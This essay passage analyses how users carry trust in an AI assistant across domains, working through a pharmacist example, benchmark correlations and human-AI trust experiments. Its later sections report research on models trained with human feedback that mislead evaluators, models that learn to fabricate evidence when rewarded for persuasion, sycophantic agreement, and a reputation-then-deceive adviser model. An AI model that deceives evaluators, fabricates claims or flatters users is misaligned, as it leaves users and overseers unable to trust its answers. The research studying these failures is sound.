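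AA-Omniscience is more informative about how often a model declines to answer instead of guessing. At launch, GPT-5 on its high setting answered 39 per cent of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81 per cent of the rest, or about 49 per cent of the total. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, answered only 16 per cent correctly and gave wrong answers to 26 per cent of the rest, or about 22 per cent of the total. Leaving out partly correct answers, 44 per cent of GPT-5's answers were right, compared with 42 per cent of Haiku's. A user who checked only the answers would have found the two about equally reliable, although GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly and Haiku guessed far less. If both kept guessing at these rates in a field where they could answer almost nothing correctly, GPT-5 would give the user many more false claims.

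### A general factor in model ability

If models that do well in one domain usually do well in others, the pharmacist has more reason to set *r* high. Researchers look for this pattern by collecting many models' scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) and calculating the weighted average that accounts for the most variance between models. If every pair of benchmarks in a set of five had a correlation of 0.71, this average would account for (1 + 4 × 0.71)/5, or 77 per cent, of the variance. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, it would account for only 20 per cent.

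Recent studies consistently find one dominant factor in AI models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that it accounted for 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found 79.4 per cent among leading models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that found 65.6 per cent. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found about half in a larger collection of benchmarks. The general factor in human intelligence tests typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

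This pattern exists partly because newer models are better at almost everything. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks, but 77 per cent after removing the trend over time. Epoch AI reports a median correlation between model rankings of 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category. It warns that comparing models released years apart raises such correlations, so the correlation may be lower among the assistants the pharmacist could choose from today.

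Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened, explaining 92 per cent of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64 per cent among those released since September 2024. The later group contained only four models, so this is weak evidence of a decline.

Most of these benchmarks test skills such as mathematics and coding. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) came closer to the pharmacist's problem by comparing academic subjects. They gave 29 models 428 usable questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test with eight subject categories. One factor was again dominant, and questions from the same subject didn't cluster together. But the models' rankings changed more from subject to subject than they would if accuracy depended on a single ability. The median correlation between models' accuracies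 in two subjects was 0.43, compared with an average of 0.68 in simulations that assumed one ability.

A figure of 0.43 was typical of simulations in which the subjects drew on separate abilities with a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6. But the study's most sensitive test found no sign of separate abilities, and it would usually have detected them if their correlation had been 0.8 or lower. The results conflict on how closely related the subjects are. The models also averaged only 17 per cent on these questions, so the study provides little evidence about the ordinary questions that a model mostly gets right.

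Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the general factor. Models may have one underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything, or they may have many unrelated abilities, all of which developers work on because customers want them. As some evidence for the second explanation, the essay cites a smaller factor that it calls "Claudiness". Claude models tended to be good at doing tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits what their developer has concentrated on. Epoch describes this factor as only borderline significant.

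If the second explanation is right, the pharmacist has less reason to extend her trust in the assistant to tenancies. Benchmarks cover subjects that developers compete on, and developers may have worked hard on medicine because they compete on it too. Probably none of them has worked on deposit rules in her city. Accuracy could then be closely correlated across the subjects developers work on, but she could infer little from it about a subject they haven't worked on.

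### Correlated across models but uneven within one

A strong general factor is compatible with large differences in accuracy within each model. In this invented example, the correlation between the two domains is perfect:

| Assistant | Medicines | Tenancy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 75% |
| B | 85% | 65% |
| C | 75% | 55% |

The assistant that is best at medicines is also best at tenancies, but every assistant scores twenty points lower on tenancies than on medicines. A factor analysis would not show that gap, because it typically rescales the scores on each benchmark to have the same average. In the pharmacist's calculation, *r* describes how the two accuracies vary together, and her starting estimates of 85 and 75 per cent have to account for the gap.

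Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains why unevenness may matter more to users than an average suggests. He compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80 per cent of the way on the long ones, so the average span under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Likewise, more of a user's questions will fall in the wide gaps in a model's knowledge than a count of the gaps would suggest. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but she still spends 80 per cent of the way on the longer ones. Similarly, a better model would make fewer errors without becoming any more even.

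This depends on Gans's assumption that users' questions are spread evenly over all possible questions. People ask more about popular subjects, which AI models tend to know best, so they may meet the gaps less often than his model implies. The assumption may fit the pharmacist's deposit question better, since a letter from her landlord prompted it rather than the subject's popularity.

She also can't use the correlation across models as her *r* without adjusting it, unless she picked her model at random and knows nothing else about it. Suppose 70 per cent of the variance in accuracy between models is general and 30 per cent is specific to each domain, which gives an *r* of 0.7 before adjustment. If she has already read enough about her assistant to remove four-fifths of the general variance, that part falls from 70 to 14 while the domain-specific part stays at 30. Her *r* is then 14/44, or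 about 0.32. She learns less about tenancies from her checks on medicines because they partly repeat what she already knew about the assistant.

In theory *r* could be negative, if a developer had improved a model on medicines at the expense of other subjects, but the negative average correlation that Krakauer found between benchmarks is no reason to set it below zero. After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that the ten correlations averaged −0.24 and that seven were negative, and interpreted this as a sign of specialisation. But the general factor was close to a plain average of the five scores, and subtracting an average from five scores leaves remainders that add up to zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

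### Choosing a value for the deposit answer

A value between 0.3 and 0.5 seems reasonable for the pharmacist. It should be below the correlations of around 0.7 that are common between benchmarks, because she knows which assistant she is using and a claim about her deposit depends heavily on local facts. It should be above zero because reading and reasoning matter in both domains. With a value in this range, her estimate for tenancies would be between 77.8 and 79.7 per cent.

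Her starting figure of 75 per cent matters more than the value of *r*. Changing *r* from 0 to 1 moves her estimate by only 9.4 points, but if she should have started at 60 per cent, her estimate will be 15 points too high whatever *r* she chooses. With an *r* of 0.4, she should expect about one in five of the assistant's claims about tenancies to be wrong, compared with about one in eighteen of its claims about medicines.

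## How people carry trust from one domain to another

In most experiments, people who come to trust an AI on one task also trust it more on the next, but it is harder to show that they carry over more trust than is justified.

### One assistant and three tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the pharmacist's situation. In it, 240 American adults used the same simulated assistant for three tasks: judging whether a sentence was grammatical, planning a one-day trip, and answering questions about pictures. The assistant gave scripted answers, which were right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures. Participants did the tasks in random order, with ten questions in each. For each question, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the assistant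 answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

People who finished one task with ten points more trust in the assistant started the next with 3.0 or 4.3 points more, depending on the statistical model. After adjustment for trust at the end of the previous task, starting trust differed by less than three points between the grammar, travel and picture tasks, which could be due to chance. Participants could hardly have guessed how the assistant's accuracy really differed between tasks, since an assistant that is right 30 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question does worse than a coin toss.

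The effect on any one decision was small. In the team's model, the odds that someone would let the assistant answer rose by about 6 to 8 per cent with an extra three or four points of trust.

Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but too little. To work out how far each person should move, the team asked beforehand what she would believe if the assistant's next answer were right and if it were wrong. Suppose she starts at 70 per cent and says that a right answer would raise this to 73 and a wrong one would lower it to 63. In the Beta calculation, the gap between those two figures is 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of observations her starting belief is worth. A gap of ten points makes *n* nine. If the next answer is right, she should move up by three points, as she said she would. On average, participants moved about half as far as this calculation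 from their own answers required.

The true rate may be somewhat higher than half. Many participants gave hypothetical answers that made no sense, such as expecting to trust the assistant less after a right answer, and the strictest analysis kept only 3,430 changes of belief. Any careless answers that remained would also lower the estimate by adding noise to the standard.

Carrying trust over from another domain does more harm when people update slowly, because a wrong starting point takes longer to correct. Suppose someone starts a new task expecting the assistant to be right 80 per cent of the time, with a belief worth ten observations, and it then gets six of ten questions right. Bayes' rule would lower her estimate to 14/20, or 70 per cent. If she moved only half as far, her estimate would still be about 75 per cent, compared with the 60 per cent she observed.

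### Whether the carry-over was a mistake

Carrying trust from one task to another is irrational only if the user believes the assistant's accuracy on one is unrelated to its accuracy on the other. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational because the three tasks were unrelated, but participants knew they were using the same assistant throughout. Someone who took the correlation between the assistant's accuracy on two tasks to be 0.3 or 0.4, and was equally unsure about both, would change their trust on the second task by three or four points for every ten-point change on the first. Participants did about the same, and this is close to what seems reasonable for the pharmacist. We therefore can't conclude from the coefficient alone that participants made a mistake.

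Part of the link between tasks may also come from people's general trust in machines rather than carry-over. Someone who generally trusts machines will tend to finish one task with high trust and start the next the same way, even if the first task had no influence on the second. Each extra point of general trust in automation, on a five-point scale, predicted starting beliefs that were 8.4 points higher. The team found that AI literacy and a liking for hard thinking couldn't explain the link between tasks, but they didn't include general trust in this check.

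When the team compared participants only with themselves, the carry-over fell from about three points in ten to 0.4, which could easily be chance. This figure is probably too low. It comes from comparing the change in a person's starting trust between the second and third tasks with the change in her finishing trust between the first and second. If she started the second task with unusually high trust, she would probably also finish it with high trust. That would make the first change look smaller and the second larger, hiding some of the carry-over.

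The random order of the tasks provides better evidence, because a participant's personality couldn't affect how accurate the assistant had been on her previous task. Each extra point of accuracy on that task raised starting trust in the next one by 0.088 points, so people who came from the picture task started about five points higher than those who came from the grammar task. If we assume that the better record had raised trust at the end of the task by 15 to 20 points, then 26% to 35% of that increase would have carried over. So some trust does pass from one task to the next, and the team's lower estimate may be about right.

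Carrying trust from one task to the next was bound to mislead people in this experiment, because the assistant had each level of accuracy exactly once. Its accuracy on the next task averaged 75 per cent after the 30 per cent task and 45 per cent after the 90 per cent task. A participant who knew this would have lowered her expectations after a good task. But real assistants that do well on one task usually do well on others too, so carrying trust over might work better outside the laboratory.

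Further tests could show whether people really make a mistake. Researchers could ask people in advance how accurate they would expect the assistant to be on travel if they learned how accurate it was on grammar, then see whether they follow their own answers. They could also give one group a series of assistants whose accuracy on two tasks rises and falls together, and another group a series of assistants for which the two are unrelated. If both groups still carried over the same amount of trust from one task to the other after plenty of practice, at least one group would be wrong.

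The third test needs only the existing data. Participants who do the picture task third have all seen the assistant's records on grammar and travel, but in different orders. Since they have the same evidence, their starting trust should be the same on average, whatever correlation they assume between the tasks. If those who did travel second trust the assistant more, they are giving too much weight to their latest experience, unless they have reason to think the assistant is changing. The published analysis pools the second and third tasks, so it doesn't settle this.

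### Trust in a system and trust in its parts

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied how people trust machines with several parts. They call trust *component-specific* if an operator judges each part by its own record, and *system-wide* if she trusts all the parts about equally, whatever their records.

Older experiments gave mixed results on whether distrust spreads from one part of a system to another. Muir and Moray (*Ergonomics*, 1996) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. When one function of an automatic component went wrong, operators also lost trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent component. Keller and Rice found broader effects in *System-Wide versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids* (2010). Their participants steered a simulated aircraft while automated aids helped them watch its gauges, and they treated a perfectly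 reliable aid much like an unreliable one. One possible explanation is that people judge parts separately when the parts look separate. If so, that is difficult with a chat assistant, because the pharmacist types her questions about medicines and her deposit into the same box and gets both answers in the same style.

Before they have any evidence, people may also expect an AI's accuracy to vary less between topics than a person's. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 203 people answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set of twelve, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. The AI models were chosen to be about as accurate as the people on each topic, but participants expected the AI to do better on average and to vary less between topics.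 Those who never saw the actual scores put the AI 3.0 points above themselves, compared with 0.8 for another person. Those who saw the scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets. But when the other player was accurate, they still rated an AI about 0.6 points higher than a person with a similar record. The models were weak by current standards, so experience with today's better assistants does not explain why participants overestimated AI.

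Distrust can spread from one system to another. Biswas and colleagues describe *One Bad Apple* (2024), in which Richardson, Sachin and Schecter had people use several algorithms for tasks such as forecasting. When one algorithm performed badly, people became less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Richardson and colleagues attribute this partly to people losing confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together. In an experiment by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), people who saw one AI do harm became more distrustful of AIs in general, and they generalised more than people who saw a human do the same.

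Whether distrust of one system should spread to another depends on what they share. If the assistant gives a wrong answer about a rare drug, the pharmacist has some reason to doubt a second assistant's answer about that drug, since leading models tend to make the same mistakes. She has almost no reason to doubt the program that calculates tablet quantities from a prescription, even if its maker also calls it AI.

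### What people infer from a single answer

Users learn about an assistant mostly one answer at a time. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements about what a model's answer to one question implies about its answer to another. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again.

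For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants' second estimate was the same as their first. The team therefore trained BERT, a small, old language model, to predict which pairs would change participants' estimates, and showed them more of those pairs.

In a final test with 492 pairs of questions, BERT usually predicted which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 81 per cent of the time. A formula that used only whether the first answer was right scored 60 per cent, and one that also used whether both questions came from the same task scored 69 per cent. So people were responding to what the questions were about, in ways that the tests' own subject headings didn't capture. BERT also predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent).

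It can be sensible for people to report no change in trust after some checks and to react more strongly to errors. If the pharmacist starts from her informed prior for medicines, one right claim raises her estimate from 85 to 86.2 per cent. With a correlation of 0.4, this adds only half a point to her estimate for tenancies, too little for most people to report. One wrong claim lowers her medicines estimate to 78.4 per cent and her tenancy estimate by 2.7 points. The wrong claim changes her estimates more because she expected it to be right.

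The paper's best-known result is that stronger models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences. To measure this, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's results. If a model was right on a question, the score was the person's belief that it would be right. If it was wrong, the score was one minus that belief, multiplied by a weight. A weight of 1 suits a user who will use the model whenever she is more than 50 per cent sure it is right, and a weight of 99 suits one who needs to be 99 per cent sure. The team then divided the result by the highest possible score. The table gives results for four of the eight models.

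| Model | Score when user needs 50% confidence | Score when user needs 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, has the highest score in the first column and the lowest in the second. But the second column's range is narrow, and the team used BERT to predict the beliefs behind these scores because it couldn't ask people about every pair.

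The second column also doesn't reflect how many mistakes each model makes. With a weight of 99, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. People's predicted belief in those wrong answers was a little over 60 per cent for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, and only slightly higher for GPT-4. Suppose the stronger model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong and the weaker one 60 (invented figures). A user who believed 63 per cent of the stronger model's errors and 61 per cent of the weaker one's would still be much safer with the stronger model, because she would accept about 13 false answers from it and 37 from the weaker one.

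A user can get more wrong answers from a better model, as the paper's example shows. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. If a user correctly sees the first model's limits, she will give it only arithmetic, and its answers will always be right. If the second model's success at multivariable calculus convinces her that it can do all mathematics, she will give it all three kinds of question. If she asks equal numbers of each, a third of its answers will be wrong.

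### Judging an AI by what people find hard

That user assumed that anyone who can do difficult calculus can also do easy calculus. This assumption works well for people. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that users also apply it to AI, a habit they call *human projection*.

The theory has two parts. In the *ability model*, a user assumes that whoever does a task has a single level of ability, and that each task has a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty, so success on a hard task is strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. In an invented example, a strong student solves 98 per cent of easy problems and 70 per cent of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80 and 20 per cent. A teacher who starts out thinking a student equally likely to be strong or weak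 should put the chance that the student is strong at about 78 per cent after the student solves one hard problem, or about 9 per cent after the student fails one easy problem.

| Result | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Probability that the student is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves an easy problem | 98% | 80% | 55% |
| Solves a hard problem | 70% | 20% | 78% |
| Fails an easy problem | 2% | 20% | 9% |
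| Fails a hard problem | 30% | 80% | 27% |

The second part concerns which tasks the user considers difficult for an AI. The theory assumes that she mixes a task's difficulty for people with its actual difficulty for the AI:

perceived difficulty = *λ* × human difficulty + (1 − *λ*) × AI difficulty

If *λ* is 1, she judges the AI exactly as she would judge a person, and if it is 0, she ignores what people find difficult. The ability model is misleading when *λ* is high and different things are difficult for the AI than for people.

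To test this, the researchers used 414 school mathematics problems and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It solved 82 per cent of them, and did about equally well on problems that people found easy and hard. The 911 participants who predicted its results were too optimistic about the easiest problems, expecting it to solve about 90 per cent, and too pessimistic about the hardest, expecting 65 per cent. Their expectations also rose more after they saw it solve a hard problem than an easy one, and fell more after they saw it fail an easy problem than a hard one. Another 222 participants predicted how a random person would do, and how hard people find a problem affected their predictions about twice as much as it affected predictions about ChatGPT. Some of that difference probably arose because people expected ChatGPT to be better at mathematics in general.

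*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a similar habit when people predict an AI's choices rather than its accuracy. People relied on their own choices about as much as they did when predicting other people's, but their predictions about the AI were less accurate.

### Handing over everything

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether more experience would correct the habit. Participants had 60 mathematics problems, 30 that people find easy and 30 that they find hard, and gave each one to either a random person or an AI. They saw whether the person or AI they picked had solved it. People solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of both. At the end, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each kind, for a larger bonus. The best choice was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones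 to the AI. On average, 72 per cent would then be solved, compared with 66 per cent if the AI did them all.

The theory predicts that a user who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI will never settle on this division. If the AI beats people on hard problems, she concludes that it is more able than they are and must beat them on easy ones too. If it does worse than people, she stops using it altogether.

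To vary the amount of projection, the researchers presented the AI to half the participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if being typed. The other half saw a "black box" with no human features. With Morgan, 34 per cent of participants gave every problem to the AI and 55 per cent chose the best division. With the black box, 15 per cent gave every problem to the AI and 73 per cent chose the best division. Most people in both groups therefore learned that the AI was better at one kind of problem and worse at the other, contrary to what the theory predicts for complete projection.

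Some people would have handed everything over to the AI because of bad luck. If a participant split the easy problems evenly between the AI and people, the AI would do better on them by chance about 17 per cent of the time. This could explain the black-box group's results, but not the difference between the groups.

These percentages come from only 117 people. An earlier round with 309 people also found that fewer handed everything to the AI when they saw the black box, but it did not find that more chose the best division. The researchers suspected that participants had misjudged which problems people found hard, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" and repeated the experiment. The black box also made people expect less of the AI from the start, but the difference in how many handed everything over remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

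An assistant with a human name and a chatty style may lead users to expect it to have the same strengths and weaknesses as a person. The pharmacist could reduce this effect by reading its answers as entries in a list of claims, as she does when she draws her sample.

### Mistakes that no person would make

In a second setting, Dreyfuss and Raux studied how people react to strange mistakes. They used Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that matches each question to one of many prewritten answers vetted by people. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to the wrong question. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or on the best brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

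The researchers found five pairs of real chatbot conversations. In each pair, users had asked the same question and got equally useless answers, but one answer was much odder than the other. The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers, followed by two failures. Half the participants saw the more reasonable failures, and half saw the odder ones. Expectations of the chatbot fell 80 per cent further after the odder failures, and trust fell 75 per cent further. Participants were then offered a link to either the chatbot or a set of parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 49 per cent of those who had seen the reasonable failures and 39 per cent of those who had seen the odder ones. Within three weeks, about 15 people in the first group (3.3 per cent) and 6 in the second (1.3 per cent) had used it.

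A bizarre answer from a human adviser would be a good reason to find another adviser. From Dewey, it may mean no more than an ordinary misunderstanding, because Dewey chooses answers by a measure of text similarity that doesn't match a person's sense of what is similar. People who rated Dewey's answers found most of them very useful. But the experiment didn't measure whether odd failures tend to come from less accurate chatbots, so it can't show that the parents were wrong to react more strongly to those failures.

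The researchers decline to call human projection an error. A user who knows little about how an AI works needs some starting assumption, and what she knows about people may help her learn faster than if she judged every kind of task separately. How far it misleads her depends on how closely the tasks an AI finds difficult match the ones people find difficult, and results from a model as old as ChatGPT 3.5 can't settle that for current assistants.

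### Too much, too little and along the wrong lines

People carry over too much trust when they expect the same accuracy in every domain, regardless of what they would otherwise have expected. The pharmacist can check for this by writing down an estimate of the assistant's accuracy on tenancies before she looks at her record on medicines. If she writes 75 per cent and later expects 94, she has carried over too much.

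Users don't always trust an assistant equally across tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used the same AI agent for several tasks. They trusted it less for drafting an email (3.1 out of 5) than for advice and other low-stakes work (about 3.9), and wanted much more say before it acted on the email. The study is tiny, and the students may have been worried about sending something they couldn't take back rather than about the agent's skill at writing emails. That kind of caution would make the pharmacist careful about sending a letter to her landlord, but it wouldn't help her notice that the advice in the letter came from the assistant's weaker domain.

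Carrying over too little trust is harder to notice, because each answer justifies only a small change. One right claim about medicines should raise her tenancy estimate by half a point, which she could reasonably ignore. But if she ignores all twenty, she misses a rise of nearly four points. The same applies to errors, and each error should change her estimate by more than a right claim does.

Even when people carry over about the right amount of trust, they can apply it to the wrong claims. The assistant is more likely to be wrong about a rule that few people have written down, even if the pharmacist could understand the rule in a minute. She may still expect it to do well on her deposit because that question seems simple next to one about drug interactions.

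## Claims that cannot be checked

The pharmacist's landlord offers to return 60 per cent of her deposit if she drops the dispute. The assistant tells her to refuse, saying she would probably win the full amount. She can look up the deadline for returning a deposit, but not what an adjudicator will decide about her carpet.

A claim is *checkable* for a user if she can find out whether it is true before she has to act, and *uncheckable* otherwise. A claim that is uncheckable for the pharmacist can be easy for a housing solicitor to check. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory is often late, confounded or missing. Dietary or career advice may take years to show results, and a job application can fail for many reasons besides bad advice. Questions about history, politics or relationships may never get a decisive answer.

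Even a clear result is only one observation. If the pharmacist refuses the offer and wins, her estimate of the assistant's accuracy on tenancies rises only from 75 to 76.3 per cent, and she may have won because the adjudicator was generous. She therefore has to rely mostly on claims she can check for evidence about those she cannot.

### Why the record might carry over

To give good advice about the offer, the assistant needs to know the deposit rules, understand the landlord's letter and weigh the considerations. Answering questions she can check takes much the same knowledge and habits, so she has good reason to doubt its advice if it gets the deadline wrong. A correct deadline is some evidence that the advice is good, but it tests only one of several things the advice depends on.

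She can treat uncheckable claims as another domain and use the same formula. Suppose she expected such claims to be right 65 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and sets *r* at 0.3. The twenty claims about medicines that she found to be right then raise her estimate to 65 + 0.3 × 9.4, or 67.8 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that models respond to the quality of an argument, which should help on questions without an agreed answer. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested whether models change their answers when a user objects. The models gave up right answers less often than wrong ones, and the objections that changed their answers were, on average, better reasoned than the original answers.

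### What training rewards

The way developers train models gives some reason to doubt that accuracy on checkable claims carries over to claims that cannot be checked. After a model has learned to predict text, developers reward it for good answers. Software can compare its answer to a maths problem with a known solution, or run the code it writes. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that this works well when there is a known answer, but fails for most real-world tasks because no program can verify the answer.

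When answers can't be checked automatically, developers rely on people's judgement or on a model that imitates it. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), for example, fits a judging model to a few human ratings and uses it to score other answers. If the judge can't recognise a mistake, a convincing wrong answer can earn as much reward as a right one. Automatic checks can also fail. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that the usual word-overlap score for search questions can reward the wrong passage, though the paper rates the gap between the check and the goal as smaller in mathematics.

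Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this worry in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. The team trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward based on public votes comparing chatbots. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. After training, they approved 9.4 percentage points more of the model's answers, but its accuracy barely improved. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 46.7 per cent of its answers before and 70.2 per cent after.

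These figures may be badly inflated. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claim. In the version on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, they accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. It is therefore unclear how strongly ordinary training produces this effect.

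In a later experiment, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained two small models by rewarding them only for shifting a listener's belief. In one set of games against a stubborn listener, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Ordinary assistants have other training goals, so they may not fabricate at anything like this rate. But the experiment shows that a model can quickly learn to invent evidence when doing so is rewarded and nothing discourages it.

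People who can't judge an answer may also become much surer of it without becoming more accurate. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the last question was one the student had been unsure about. Students' average confidence rose from 21 to 76 per cent after they discussed it with the AI adviser, while their accuracy went from 51 to 47 per cent. The adviser argued for the right answer only about half the time, so accuracy could rise only if students could tell its good arguments from its bad ones.

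### Agreement with the user

An answer can also win approval by matching what the user already thinks. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter and agree *sycophancy*. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's training data that found agreement with the user's views to be among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. It also describes ELEPHANT, a 2025 test in which 11 models, in 48 per cent of cases, supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. If the pharmacist and her landlord each asked such a model whether they were being unreasonable, it might reassure both, and neither could look up the answer.

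If an assistant adopts a user's view under pressure, its agreement doesn't confirm that view. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, a casual but assertive objection changed the model's answer 84.5 per cent of the time, whether the answer had been right or wrong. The study suggests starting a new session and asking the model to evaluate both positions. The user could also leave their own opinion out of the question, since other work has found that simply stating an opinion is enough to make models agree.

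Researchers disagree about where sycophancy comes from. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed several open models through each stage of training and found that sycophancy arose mainly when they learned from ordinary text and example answers, while training on human preferences played a secondary role. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophancy can also pass from one model to another during preference training, even through neutral data. If these findings hold for commercial assistants, more careful human raters would remove only part of the sycophancy.

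### Sobel's adviser

Training might make an assistant accurate on claims that can be checked and merely convincing on others, without anybody intending it. The economist Joel Sobel studied advisers who might do this on purpose. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), he modelled a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are unknown. Because only actions can show reliability, an adviser benefits from building a reputation for being accurate and useful, and in some situations then benefits from using that reputation to deceive.

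Suppose an ill-meaning adviser gains 1 point if the user acts on a lie about a small matter and 100 if she acts on a lie about a large one. The user learns the truth after each decision and never listens again once she catches a lie. She faces twenty small matters, then a large one. By lying about a small matter, the adviser would gain 1 point but lose the chance to gain 100, so it tells the truth about all twenty and lies about the large one.

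Suppose the pharmacist starts out 90 per cent sure that her adviser means well. If a well-meaning adviser and an ill-meaning one would both certainly get all twenty checkable claims right, her belief after twenty successes is

(0.9 × 1)/(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9

If a user starts out 90 per cent sure that her adviser means well, checking its small claims may teach her that it knows its subject, but she should still be only 90 per cent sure that it means well, because an ill-meaning adviser would know the subject too. If an ill-meaning adviser would certainly lie about the large matter, she can't be more than 90 per cent sure of its claim about that matter, however many small ones she checks.

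Her checks would be more useful if the ill-meaning adviser sometimes lied about small matters too. The table assumes that both advisers are equally knowledgeable and that she would catch any lie among the twenty claims.

| Chance that an ill-meaning adviser lies on each small claim | Chance that it tells no lies in twenty | Her belief in good intentions after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% |
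| 1% | 82% | 91.7% |
| 5% | 36% | 96.2% |
| 20% | 1% | 99.9% |

An adviser may also want a particular decision whatever the facts are. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, worked out what to believe in that case. Suppose the pharmacist asks whether to hire a legal service, and thinks a yes and a no equally likely to be right. A well-meaning adviser is right with probability *γ*, and a biased one always recommends the service. If *λ* is the probability that the adviser means well, the chance that a recommendation to hire is right is

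(1 − *λ* + *λγ*)/(2 − *λ*)

With *λ* at 90 per cent and *γ* at 80 per cent, advice to hire the service would be right 74.5 per cent of the time. If *λ* is only 50 per cent, that falls to 60 per cent. Advice not to hire the service would be right 80 per cent of the time in either case, because only a well-meaning adviser would give it. She can therefore give more credit to advice that goes against the adviser's suspected interest.

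Morris also shows that a well-meaning adviser may distort advice to avoid looking biased. An assistant trained to seem impartial might similarly give a vaguer answer about contested history than the evidence supports, though his model doesn't cover that case.

### How well the model fits an assistant

Sobel's argument requires an adviser that has lasting aims of its own, can predict which lies the user will catch, and values future influence enough to wait. An assistant that keeps no memory between conversations can't plan around its record with a particular user, and none of these studies of training and persuasion shows an ordinary assistant building up trust in order to exploit it later. The company behind an assistant could fit Sobel's argument better. It might expect users to check doses and prices, and profit from a product recommendation that few check.

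The arithmetic applies even if nobody plans to deceive. If training has made the assistant accurate only where graders could spot mistakes, it will pass the pharmacist's twenty checks just as an assistant that is accurate everywhere would, so she can't tell from a clean record which one she has. She also can't count on sensing the difference between an error and a deception, since the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment couldn't.

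An uncheckable claim is also riskier than the large matter the adviser lies about in Sobel's model. In that model, the user later discovers the lie and stops listening. If the user never discovers the lie, the adviser can keep its reputation and lie again.

Too much suspicion can also do harm. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes. They correctly report that a goal was onside, but he disallows it. The pharmacist could similarly lose part of her deposit by ignoring good advice because she can't rule out a bad motive.

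### Checks that still help

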